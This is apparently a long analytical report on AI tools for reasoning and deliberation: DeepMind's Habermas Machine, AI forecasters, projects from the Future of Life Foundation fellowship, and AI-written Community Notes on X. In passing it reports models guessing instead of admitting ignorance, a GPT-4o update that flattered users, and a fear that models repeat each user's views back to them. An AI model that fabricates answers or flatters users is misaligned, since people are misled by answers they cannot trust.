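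Coefficient Giving's expectation that developers would reduce fabricated facts by default has held for Google so far, and less clearly for OpenAI. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%. This rise may overstate the problem, because a model that learns more facts can give fewer wrong answers in total even as its rate goes up. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability and reached second place, so a developer can evidently come close to the top of the market with a model that usually guesses when it doesn't know. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also lost 14 points on a test of questions about software because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts, which customers may never notice.

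Yet these companies compete for many of the same customers, and their rates range from 4% to 59%, so incentives can't fully determine the outcome. Google also seems to have gained from its restraint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fewer hallucinations were among the main reasons that model drew level with GPT-6 Astra on the index.

The index gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. In the current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, avoiding guesses counts for 5% of the total score and factual accuracy for another 10%. If the score changes in proportion to the guessing rate, a developer that cut its model's rate from 59% to 9% would gain 2.5 points. In November, only one point separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5.

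Coefficient Giving had hoped that public evaluations might set off "a race to the top" among developers, and this looks a little like the start of one. But a commercial firm runs the test, so the market is also supplying some of the measurement, in this case for short factual questions. Those are easier and quicker to mark than a slanted summary of a political dispute.

### Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine

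Google DeepMind spent years on software that helps strangers agree about questions such as the voting age, though the argument from incentives, in its simplest form, implies that a developer would have little reason to do so. It published the results in the journal *Science* in October 2024, five months before Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on 5,734 adults in the UK. The researchers called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

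A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. One language model reads the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the leading drafts. The participants then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, selects the best one the same way, and presents it to the group. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

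The voting rule matters a good deal. Suppose two people want votes at 16, two want to keep the age at 18, and one wants to try votes at 16 in local elections first. The local trial is everybody else's second choice. If the machine counted only first choices, the trial would come last with one vote. The Schulze method, a rule the machine can use, compares the drafts in pairs, and the trial beats each of the others by three votes to two. The researchers also wanted a rule that keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote, since a language model asked for many drafts will write some that are almost the same. Because the rule uses only rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how much they hate an option. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team removed parts of the system in turn, the simulated election contributed most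 to people's approval of the statements.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and were offered a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summed up the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

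People's positions also moved. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five such discussions. In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. Mediation therefore seems to have had an effect that exposure to other views alone did not. Whether the mediator was a machine may not have mattered, because groups also moved closer together in the rounds where the human's statement won.

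The minority influenced the wording of the statements more than the outcome. Minority members made up 29% of the groups that disagreed, and their opinions carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinion shifted more often towards the majority than away from it.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Some critics object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument of Volpe, who points out that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In their view, a statement can set out a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair record of continuing disagreement.

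The project also bears on whether people should trust a developer with such a tool. In spring 2023 the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who met for three one-hour sessions without the expert testimony that real assemblies hear. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. If a company's software is involved in a 12-point shift on asylum, voters will want to know whether the software caused it. The researchers found no reliable link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved. That is reassuring, but a test of this size could miss a modest bias, and the company's own staff designed the test. The designers also choose the voting rule, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that a different rule could deliberately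 amplify the minority.

Google DeepMind made the questions and data public, which lets others repeat the analysis. But in January 2026, more than a year after the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues were still describing the technical, empirical and theoretical advances that AI mediation needs before it can fully achieve its promise in public decisions. Developers had built a high-quality deliberation tool, but a published experiment was of limited help to a city council that wanted to use one.

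### Other tools from developers

Several developers worked with Polis, an open-source platform on which people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Its software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements that different groups support. This is a form of bridging, which means ranking statements by support from people who usually disagree. Polis largely ignores the reasons people give, which language models are well suited to reading. In 2023, Anthropic staff co-wrote a paper about using language models with Polis. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, also used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave.

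Anthropic and OpenAI were using public deliberation mainly to settle questions about their own products. This gave them a motive that was missing from the argument from incentives, but not necessarily a reason to maintain deliberation software for a town with a planning dispute. Google's Jigsaw unit came closer to doing that when it released free sensemaking tools, which use a language model to sort thousands of public comments by topic and summarise where people agree. In 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used these tools with Polis to consult residents about the county's future.

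Developers were quickest with research assistants. Google released its Deep Research feature in December 2024, and OpenAI released a product of the same name in February 2025. Both search the web for several minutes and write a report with citations, which covers much of what a fact-tracer would do. Both were on sale before Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published their proposal and before Coefficient Giving's call, so nobody needed a grant to speed up the basic product. The call had predicted that developers would add search and reasoning features, and it asked applicants to assume these would exist and build on top of them. X, which has the same owner as the AI developer xAI, has also taken up fact-checking by letting AI programs write notes that correct misleading posts.

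### Forecasting, where the market arrived

The argument from incentives is weakest for forecasting, as Forethought conceded in 2026. It wrote that the appetite for investment "probably already exists" and that a good tool would win users by building an impressive track record. Forecasts are easy to score and valuable to anyone who trades, so by Coefficient Giving's own reasoning, companies should want to improve them.

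Companies did build AI forecasters. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a start-up founder told him his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander it was beating the stock market by 25%. It let him try its forecaster on a question about the common cold, which took five minutes and cost $8. The answer cited 212 sources. Forecasters like these are software built around an AI developer's model.

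General models are catching up without much special help. That same month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked first, but models from the developers xAI and Google DeepMind were in the same group. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews a series of tournaments, found that the biggest difference between strong and weak bots was whether they used one of the leading models.

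That still leaves some room for specialists. Alexander cites an investigation by the forecasting site Metaculus, which estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Several people in the field told him it was worth more by mid-2026. The Metaculus estimate is one of the few measurements of how far ahead of general models a specialised tool can be, and it falls within the range that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had guessed. But investors and traders were paying for that lead, so a philanthropist who funds another general forecaster may only add a competitor. The better openings are probably in questions that nobody can make money from answering, such as how a proposed treaty would affect the risk of war.

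Profit also creates a trust problem, because a firm that bets on its forecasts has a reason to keep the best ones to itself. Nonprofits can be biased too. Alexander used two AI forecasters to estimate the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause to which his own movement had committed much of its money. The estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

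Alexander also gave a reason to doubt Coefficient Giving's premise that customers overlook bias, at least where the bias is political and visible. He thinks customers are hypersensitive to any sign of political partisanship, and that a few embarrassing incidents at Google and xAI pushed most companies towards neutrality. But neutrality is a different goal from accuracy. A model can satisfy customers on both sides by declining to take a position or, as Alexander fears, by working out what each user thinks and repeating it back.

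### Which version survives

Developers produced research assistants early and general models that forecast well, and Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on AI mediation than most outside teams could afford. The flat prediction that developers would not build reasoning tools was therefore wrong. Coefficient Giving and Forethought never quite made that prediction, and their caveats have proved more accurate than the simple version people tend to remember.

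The claim about delay still holds for tools that have no obvious paying customer. The Habermas Machine is the clearest example, because the research was strong but the tool needed more work before a council could use it. An outside team could plausibly do some of that work sooner, such as adding fact-checking and expert testimony or trying the method on real decisions. For research assistants and ordinary forecasting, a funder would need a specific reason to think that no developer or start-up was about to do the same thing.

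The claim about trust has better support than its critics might expect, though nobody has shown that an outsider's tool would be more honest. The GPT-4o update is good evidence that pleasing users can make a model less truthful and that a developer may release it anyway, but it is a single incident, and the company reversed it within days. The wide range of guessing rates suggests that developers can do much better when they choose to, and perhaps when someone publishes the comparison. This supports Forethought's compromise of having outsiders test the tools, particularly for mild flattery and slanted summaries, which users seldom notice and are harder to mark than a wrong date. Such tests are also much cheaper than building a rival to ChatGPT, and they remain useful whoever makes the tools.

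## July to October 2025: the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

In May 2025, two months after Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published their proposal, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) offered to pay people to spend the summer working on AI tools for human reasoning. FLF wrote that it thought such AI "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It reasoned that the arrival of powerful AI could disorient leaders, who might misunderstand what is happening, or understand it and still fail to act together. Better tools might calm races to build dangerous technology, stop small cliques from exploiting less organised groups, and prevent catastrophic errors of judgement. FLF thought this held whether AI progress was sudden or gradual.

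For a tool to be "decisive", somebody has to build one that works, the people in charge have to use it at the right moment, and it has to change what they do in a way that matters. In its announcement, FLF argued well for the importance of good judgement but said little about how a summer's prototypes would reach anyone in charge. It also presented coordination tools as a defence against cliques. They could be, but cliques could also use them, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had worried. FLF wanted the tools to help "everyone", but a prototype's first users are usually people its builder knows.

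A more modest reason for FLF's fellowship was that many people had not yet had time to take these possibilities seriously. FLF asked fellows to explore and discuss useful applications, draw up roadmaps and build prototypes, with advice from experts in related fields. It offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for the 12 weeks from 14 July to 3 October, $5,000 of computing power, and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The job posting, FLF's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, was open to applicants worldwide, including people early in their careers. Ben Goldhaber, a member of FLF's staff, already had experience running an office like this. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI lists him under FLF in its profile *Ben Goldhaber* and says he directed its FAR.Labs workspace until early 2025.

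FLF described the format as somewhere between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows would finish by presenting their work to possible funders, including FLF. FLF said it would be excited to support some fellows for longer or help them start organisations.

About 30 people took part in the programme, which had three phases and ended with a demo day. By then the fellows had about 25 projects to show, so most of them probably worked alone. One person can make a convincing prototype in 12 weeks, but would struggle to also run a controlled trial of it in that time.

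The projects fall into five groups by purpose. For each group, the table gives examples and a result that would show that a tool of that type was working.

| Purpose | Examples | A result that would show it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking and evidence | An AI writer of corrective notes for X; the Society Library's information pipeline | Its corrections and summaries survive independent checking |
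| Forecasting and foresight | Sentinel; Deep Future | For forecasts, a good Brier score on hard questions |
| Negotiation | Negotiation Station | Both sides do better than they would have without it |
| Group decisions | Chord; Polis 2.0; Deliberation Markets | No agreed measure |
| Evaluations | DeliberationBench | Its scores predict how a model affects real users |

### Watching the news for catastrophes

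Sentinel looks for early signs of a global catastrophe. It calls itself an open-source intelligence organisation, which means it works from public information. Its leaders are Nuño Sempere, who co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, and Rai Sur, who co-founded a cryptocurrency company.

NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron* documents the program that collects stories from Google News, the worldwide news database GDELT, Wikipedia's current events page, a Chinese military news site, and announcements of arms sales and presidential actions. Language models then discard stories unrelated to events that could kill more than a million people or to the precursors of such events. The program groups the remaining stories, so that fifty reports of one missile test appear together, and a person goes through the groups and removes any irrelevant stories the models missed. Forecasters discuss the rest and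 publish a weekly brief.

The person checks the stories that pass the filter because serious warnings are rare. Suppose the program collects 10,000 stories in a day and five of them matter. A filter that keeps four of the five and wrongly passes 2% of the others will leave about 204 stories, of which four are worth reading. She can read 204 headlines in a morning. A stricter filter would save her time but might lose one of the four.

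Cost limits how much Sentinel can monitor. In a November 2025 appeal for donations in *Sentinel*, rai and NunoSempere (2025) said they wanted to follow about 100,000 Reddit communities for signs of new diseases, unrest or AI accidents. A shallow reading costs about 50 cents per community, so one pass over all of them would cost $50,000. They had found that a cheaper model could pick up useful signals on a first pass. If it ruled out 95% of the communities, reading the rest with the expensive model would cost only $2,500.

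The weekly brief turns some of this news into questions with deadlines. In January, Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) asked whether the US would strike Iranian territory before April. The answer was yes, as the US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February.

Over all its questions, Sentinel had a Brier score of 0.1777 by November 2025. This beats the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but Sur and Sempere said it was unclear what else to compare it with, since they don't select questions for difficulty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about the same score on events that each had a 23% chance (0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.18), and about 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. So Sentinel's score could come from excellent forecasts of very uncertain events or from mediocre forecasts of easier ones. Comparing Sentinel with other forecasters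 on the same questions would show which is true.

Sentinel's leaders also estimated how much it would reduce existential risk with its full budget of about $1.6 million. Their central estimate was 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a range from 0.4 to 11. A reduction of 3.5 basis points would lower a 10% risk to 9.965%, at a cost of roughly $460,000 per basis point. For comparison, they imagined $20 billion being available to prevent a 10% risk, which comes to $20 million per basis point. Sentinel would cost a fifth of that, $4 million per basis point, even at their lowest estimate of its effect.

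They warned that the estimate might be too optimistic because it was their own. I think that warning would be enough if the money were going mainly to forecasts that people already act on.

 

But a warning helps only if somebody responds to it, and Sentinel had cut back on emergency response that year for lack of money. In mid-2026 it still described its response team as "somewhat inactive".

In the year to November 2025, the brief's subscribers rose from 552 to 3,936, and 39 of them paid a total of $26,100 a year, although the brief was available for free. It is hard to credit the fellowship with much of this, because Sentinel had already raised money in November 2024, and rai and NunoSempere described the year's progress without mentioning FLF.

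### Planning for several futures

Deep Future, by Gordon Brander, is for questions where a single forecast could mislead. It automates scenario planning, which the US military and the research organisation RAND developed during the Cold War. A planner works out several different futures and looks for a strategy that would do tolerably well in most of them. In *Deep Future*, Brander divides the work into seven stages, illustrated here with an invented case:

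1. The user settles on a question with a date, such as whether a European carmaker will be able to get enough rare-earth magnets in 2035.
2. The software gathers evidence of forces already at work, such as export controls, new mines and motors that need no magnets.
3. It ranks these forces by impact and uncertainty, and examines how they affect one another.
4. It picks two important, uncertain forces and crosses them. Export controls may tighten or loosen, and the new motors may succeed or fail, which gives four scenarios.
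5. It describes each scenario and how governments and companies would behave in it, sometimes by playing out a war game.
6. It lists early signs of each scenario, such as a fall in export licences, and watches for them.
7. It looks for strategies that hold up across the scenarios, and for contingency plans where none does.

A fixed program would handle this badly, because a discovery at the fifth stage can send the planner back to the second. Brander therefore used an AI agent that decides when to move on and when to go back. It has a memory for earlier findings, a few tools, and a library of prompts adapted from established planning methods. He wrote that it could complete a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes. He judged the early versions "not as good as an experienced facilitator", but thought the speed would let people plan for many more questions and watch for early signs around the clock.

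Scenarios are much harder to score than forecasts, because if the software describes four futures without saying how likely each one is, there is no probability to check. Brander pointed out that users can trace each assumption back to the facts and trends the agent found at the start. This lets them check that the inputs are real, but not whether the four scenarios left out the one that will happen. Finnveden's past-casting might help with that. A tester could give the agent only material from before 2020 and see whether any of its scenarios for the next decade included a pandemic, provided that the underlying model hadn't been trained on anything about Covid.

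A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's newsletter. The reader thought much of the value comes from putting the right people in a room and making them think about the future for a while. If software does the thinking, the reader argued, decision-makers may lose the skill, feel less connected to future generations, and consider only the options the software presents. The reply was that Brander holds a similar view, and that tools should help people do more scenario planning themselves. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether a busy organisation would use the time it saved for more planning.

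This seems to me the right worry for a tool whose main selling point is speed.

A later version may partly address this. In *Deep Future on the Orthogonal Bet*, Brander describes software that tests the user's strategies against simulated futures, so people come up with the strategies themselves.

### Bargaining, group decisions and maps of arguments

Negotiation Station applied AI to bargaining. In an invented example, two towns, Norton and Weston, plan to share a swimming pool but disagree about its site and opening hours. Norton values getting its way on the site at 6 points and on the hours at 2, while Weston values the site at 2 and the hours at 6. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 4 points. If Norton chooses the site and Weston the hours, each gets 6. They may never find this trade, because neither wants to admit that it cares little about an issue on which it could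 offer a concession in return for something else. If both towns give their priorities to software in confidence, it can find the trade at once.

Confidentiality doesn't make people honest, though. Suppose the software looks for the deal that makes the towns' stated gains equal and as large as possible, and Norton claims the site is worth only 3 points to it. The software will give Norton the site and, to equalize the stated gains, three-eighths of what it wants on the hours. Norton's real gain rises to 6.75 points and Weston's falls to 3.75. A tool that works well for cooperative volunteers could therefore fail between real opponents.

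Researchers elsewhere were working on the same problem. AI Today's *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* summarises a system by Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus that uses a series of language-model modules for the stage before mediation itself. In first evaluations, the system matched human mediators on key measures. Their work appeared in June 2026, eight months after the fellowship ended, so any lead the fellowship had in this area was probably short. A similar comparison with human mediators would show whether Negotiation Station works well.

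Chord was a tool for group decisions, and its builders later founded a company, Sylience. Software for large groups has to address the fact that live conversation works poorly beyond about eight people. In an hour, eight people can speak for seven and a half minutes each, but forty people get only 90 seconds each. One known solution is to split the forty into eight groups of five, with an AI agent in each group to pass on the best points from the others. Each person can then speak for 12 minutes, minus the time the agents use. But the agents decide which arguments reach the other groups, and they may overlook good ones.

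The Society Library is a nonprofit that collects the arguments, claims and evidence on contested questions and arranges them so that readers can see what supports what. An information pipeline for this has to find the relevant documents, extract the claims, merge those that mean the same thing, and link each one to the evidence for and against it. Merging requires care because similar claims can need different evidence. Evidence that nuclear power is safer than coal, for example, may not show that nuclear power is safe. Errors also build up across the four steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 81% of the claims come through without a mistake (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

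People may still not trust an accurate tool. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter, who had looked at the fellows' presentations, asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply on FLF's behalf was that builders would partly find out as they went, and could fix problems by changing the model or the prompts. But the reader was mainly concerned that half of the people the projects hoped to mobilise would see even perfectly fair models as left-wing, and the other half would see them as right-wing. Changing a prompt won't reassure someone who already suspects bias, even if it removes the bias. The reader suggested building a separate model for all these projects and publishing everything that went into its training. Sentinel has a cheaper approach, which is to have about half of its forecasters lean left and half lean right. Its leaders believe this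 earns them credibility with readers on the right.

### What a demo can show

A demo can prove that current models are capable of a task, such as producing a sensible set of scenarios in 15 minutes. It also lets funders see how a tool feels to use, which is hard to convey in a proposal.

A demonstration is poor evidence of reliability, because the presenter usually chooses the example. If a tool gives a good answer one time in three and its builder tries five examples beforehand, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, and the audience will see that one. Letting the audience choose the question would remove this problem. Running the same question through an ordinary research assistant, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, would show whether the specialized tool adds anything.

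Even a fair demo is shown to people who chose to come. It can't show whether a ministry would use the tool on a busy workday, or whether using it would improve the ministry's decisions.

### What the money bought

Thirty stipends come to between $750,000 and $1.5 million, and $5,000 of computing power for each fellow adds $150,000. The total is about $0.9 to $1.65 million, or $36,000 to $66,000 for each of 25 projects, before staff, premises and events. Sentinel was running on about $300,000 a year, so the same money would have funded it for about three to five and a half years.

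How good a bargain this was depends on how many projects lasted. According to the reply in Forethought's newsletter, fellows were continuing several of them in early 2026, in several cases with FLF's support. "Several" could mean quite different prices:

| Projects that last | Cost of each, low estimate | Cost of each, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| 5 | $180,000 | $330,000 |
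| 10 | $90,000 | $165,000 |

If half of the lasting projects would have existed anyway, as Sentinel, the obvious example, would have, these figures double. The table also leaves out what fellows learned from projects they dropped, which may be worth a lot in such a young field.

Sentinel was still publishing in April 2026, when its sixteenth roundup of the year came out (Sempere, 2026), and it was looking for more staff that summer. Deep Future got its own website, and Brander began recruiting a limited number of founding partners early on. Sylience shows that Chord's builders expected to find customers, though groups might buy the software without making better decisions. Projects that stopped are harder to trace because people seldom announce that they have abandoned a prototype.

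Asked in early 2026 about more fellowships, someone answering for FLF said it was considering them but was "currently uncertain". FLF does not appear to have announced a second round since, although it ran a competition in 2026. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because for the price of another 25 prototypes, FLF could give ten of the existing projects $90,000 to $165,000 each. At the $120,000 a year that Sentinel's leaders budgeted for an engineer, each grant would pay for roughly nine to sixteen months of one person's work, long enough to test a tool on people who didn't help build it.

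## What four of the fellowship's tools do, and what tests of them show

Outsiders can check some of the fellowship's tools far more easily than others. The easiest to check is a program by Nathan Young and Robert Gordon that writes fact-checks for X, because X publishes the notes, their ratings and the scoring code. Polis 2.0, by Colin Megill and colleagues, uses a score that anyone can recalculate, though a high score doesn't mean a group decided well. Siddarth Srinivasan's Deliberation Markets turns written arguments into forecasts, but the evidence for it so far is little more than a demonstration. The fourth tool, DeliberationBench, tests whether chatbots change people's political opinions in an acceptable way.

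### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short, sourced corrections to posts on X. One volunteer proposes a note, and others rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if it gets support from people who usually disagree with each other, a method called bridging. If X counted votes instead, the political side with more volunteers could approve its own notes and block the other side's.

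To work out who usually disagrees, X fits one formula to all the ratings, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, explain its terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. The viewpoints are numbers that the software infers from the pattern of ratings. It uses no labels for anyone's politics, but the numbers closely match left and right. When the viewpoints of a rater and a note have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note term is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for everything else. X's basic rule is to show a note if this term is at least 0.4, though the working system has extra adjustments and X sometimes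 revises it.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about a tax cut. Eighty lean right (viewpoint +1) and twenty lean left (−1). They are all equally generous, so their rater terms are zero, and the overall mean is 0.3.

| | Helpful votes, right | Helpful votes, left | Total | Note viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
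| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for raters on the right and 0 for those on the left. A note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5 do this exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Three-quarters of each side liked note B, so its viewpoint is zero and its note term is 0.45, the difference between 0.3 and 0.75. Note A got more votes, but in the formula the raters' politics account for most of them.

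The real calculation leans further in this direction. It penalises large numbers, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The software therefore attributes a rating to politics where possible. The penalty also holds down the score of any note that has few ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, with two viewpoint numbers for each person instead of a single left-right number, and the note term still separated the notes that X had published from those it had rejected.

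### The first approved AI note

X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, during the fellowship. AI programs could now propose notes, but only people could rate them.

In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young described how his and Gordon's program worked. It took posts on which enough users had requested a note and sent each one to Perplexity, an AI search service, which returned a summary of relevant articles with citations. A Claude model drafted a note from the summary. The program then opened the note's link to check that the page existed and supported the note. It discarded the draft if the post was sarcastic, if the correction was trivial, or if the note only said that something hadn't happened. The program was prone to that last mistake, denying an event on the basis of a handful of search results. Under its instructions, a note saying that President Trump had been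 seen golfing on 29 August was better than one calling the rumour of his death false.

The program wrote the first AI note that X's raters approved. "Several" more followed, and within three weeks people had seen its notes over 700,000 times. Young didn't say how many notes there were. If there were only a few, one popular post could account for most of the views. The views also don't show whether anyone believed the corrections. Young himself called the program "mediocre".

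He also thanked the Future of Life Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and doubted that he and Gordon would have done the work without their money. As a grantee he isn't neutral, but few of the fellowship's projects provide even this much evidence that the work would not have happened without the funding.

### AI notes against human ones

The most careful comparison is in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, built a different AI note writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts.

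X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI ones. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes also got fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes, which lowers their scores because of the penalty described above. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes did slightly better, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. With so few ratings, very few notes of either kind would have passed the threshold, and the difference in how many passed could easily be chance.

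Individual raters also preferred the AI notes, but by a small margin. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the other comparisons. Its advantage was largest among moderates and shrank towards both political extremes, faster on the right.

The think tank R Street (2026) reported a much larger gap after analysing 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Among notes that went through a full review, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, against 68.5% of human notes. However, most notes never get a full review. Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025 were still unrated, and that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human ones.

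The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. In Li and Bakker's sample, raters approved 13.07% of the AI notes and rejected 1.12%, while they approved 18.02% of the human notes and rejected 4.13%. Among notes that were either approved or rejected, the approval rate was 92% for the AI and 81% for people. A measure like R Street's would therefore put the AI ahead, even though X showed a larger share of the human notes. Having fewer notes to reject saves the volunteers some effort, but readers benefit only from notes they can see.

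All these figures measure whether people approved of the notes, which doesn't establish that the notes were accurate. Li and Bakker looked at the reasons people gave when they were not fully satisfied with a note. These people marked the AI notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% against 23%). The AI notes did better on sources and neutral language, but people more often said the post didn't need a note (37% against 26%), often because the program had taken a joke literally. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and video, which are hard to check by searching the web.

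### How independent is the approval?

Bridging works as a substitute for a fact-check only if raters give their own opinions. Since September 2022, X has scored volunteers on how often their ratings match a note's final status, and newcomers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues think this encourages people to guess what everyone else will approve. After the rule came in, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, which could have changed who took part. The researchers tried to allow for changes in membership by comparing existing raters with newcomers. The two groups' viewpoints shifted differently, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

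Notes can also lose approval after they are displayed, and writing good notes faster does not prevent this. Chuai and colleagues studied notes from 2022 to 2024, before AI writers were introduced, and found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost that status and disappeared. Once a note was displayed, people who usually agreed with its author rated it more favourably, and people who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

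### The first twelve hours

Speed is the strongest argument for AI writers. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a note attached within 12 hours cut a post's reposts by about 50%, while one attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. Fortune (2025) reported that notes took 14 days on average to appear, and that more than 90% never did. A few very slow notes can inflate an average, but many must have arrived after most readers had already seen the post.

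X controls how early an AI writer can start on a post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes four feeds of posts as of June 2026. New writers get the smallest, where the median post is already ten hours old. That leaves two of the twelve hours to write the note and collect the ten ratings that are effectively the minimum for approval. In the largest feed, the median age is about three hours. To use that feed, a writer needs at least 100 more notes approved than rejected within 90 days.

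X also holds AI writers to a higher standard than people. Of the human notes that get enough ratings to count, raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0%, a net success rate of 1.4%. An AI writer needs a net success rate of at least 5% to leave the smallest feed, and 20% to submit the maximum of 500 notes a day. These rules protect volunteers from a flood of bad notes, but they also favour teams with the resources to write many good ones.

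X's own team benefited most. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and their Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. Community Writer has to follow the same public rules as everyone else, and SpaceXAI has published its code. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI combined, rose by 86% in the year after X admitted the first AI writer.

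Miller and colleagues think AI notes add to human ones, because 42% of the posts with an approved note had only AI notes. But volunteers may have skipped some of those posts because a good note was already there, so the 42% may include posts that a person would otherwise have written a note on.

SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on what raters had previously found helpful, and other parts of the program discard drafts or delete submitted notes that raters seem unlikely to approve. This somewhat resembles training on users' thumbs-up ratings, which contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Bridging gives more protection because the writer has to satisfy people who disagree with one another, but a false note that both sides find plausible would still get through. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published in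 2024, before AI wrote any notes. A similar audit of the accuracy of AI notes would be more useful than another comparison of approval rates.

The fellowship probably gained some months here. X had built the interface itself, and three members of its staff co-wrote *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which proposed letting AI write notes while people decide which to show. The paper came out the same month that X admitted the first AI writer. X would very likely have had AI notes without Young and Gordon, though perhaps with fewer outsiders writing them. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. This concentration makes it more important that some of the accounts belong to someone other than X.

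### Polis 2.0: agreement across groups

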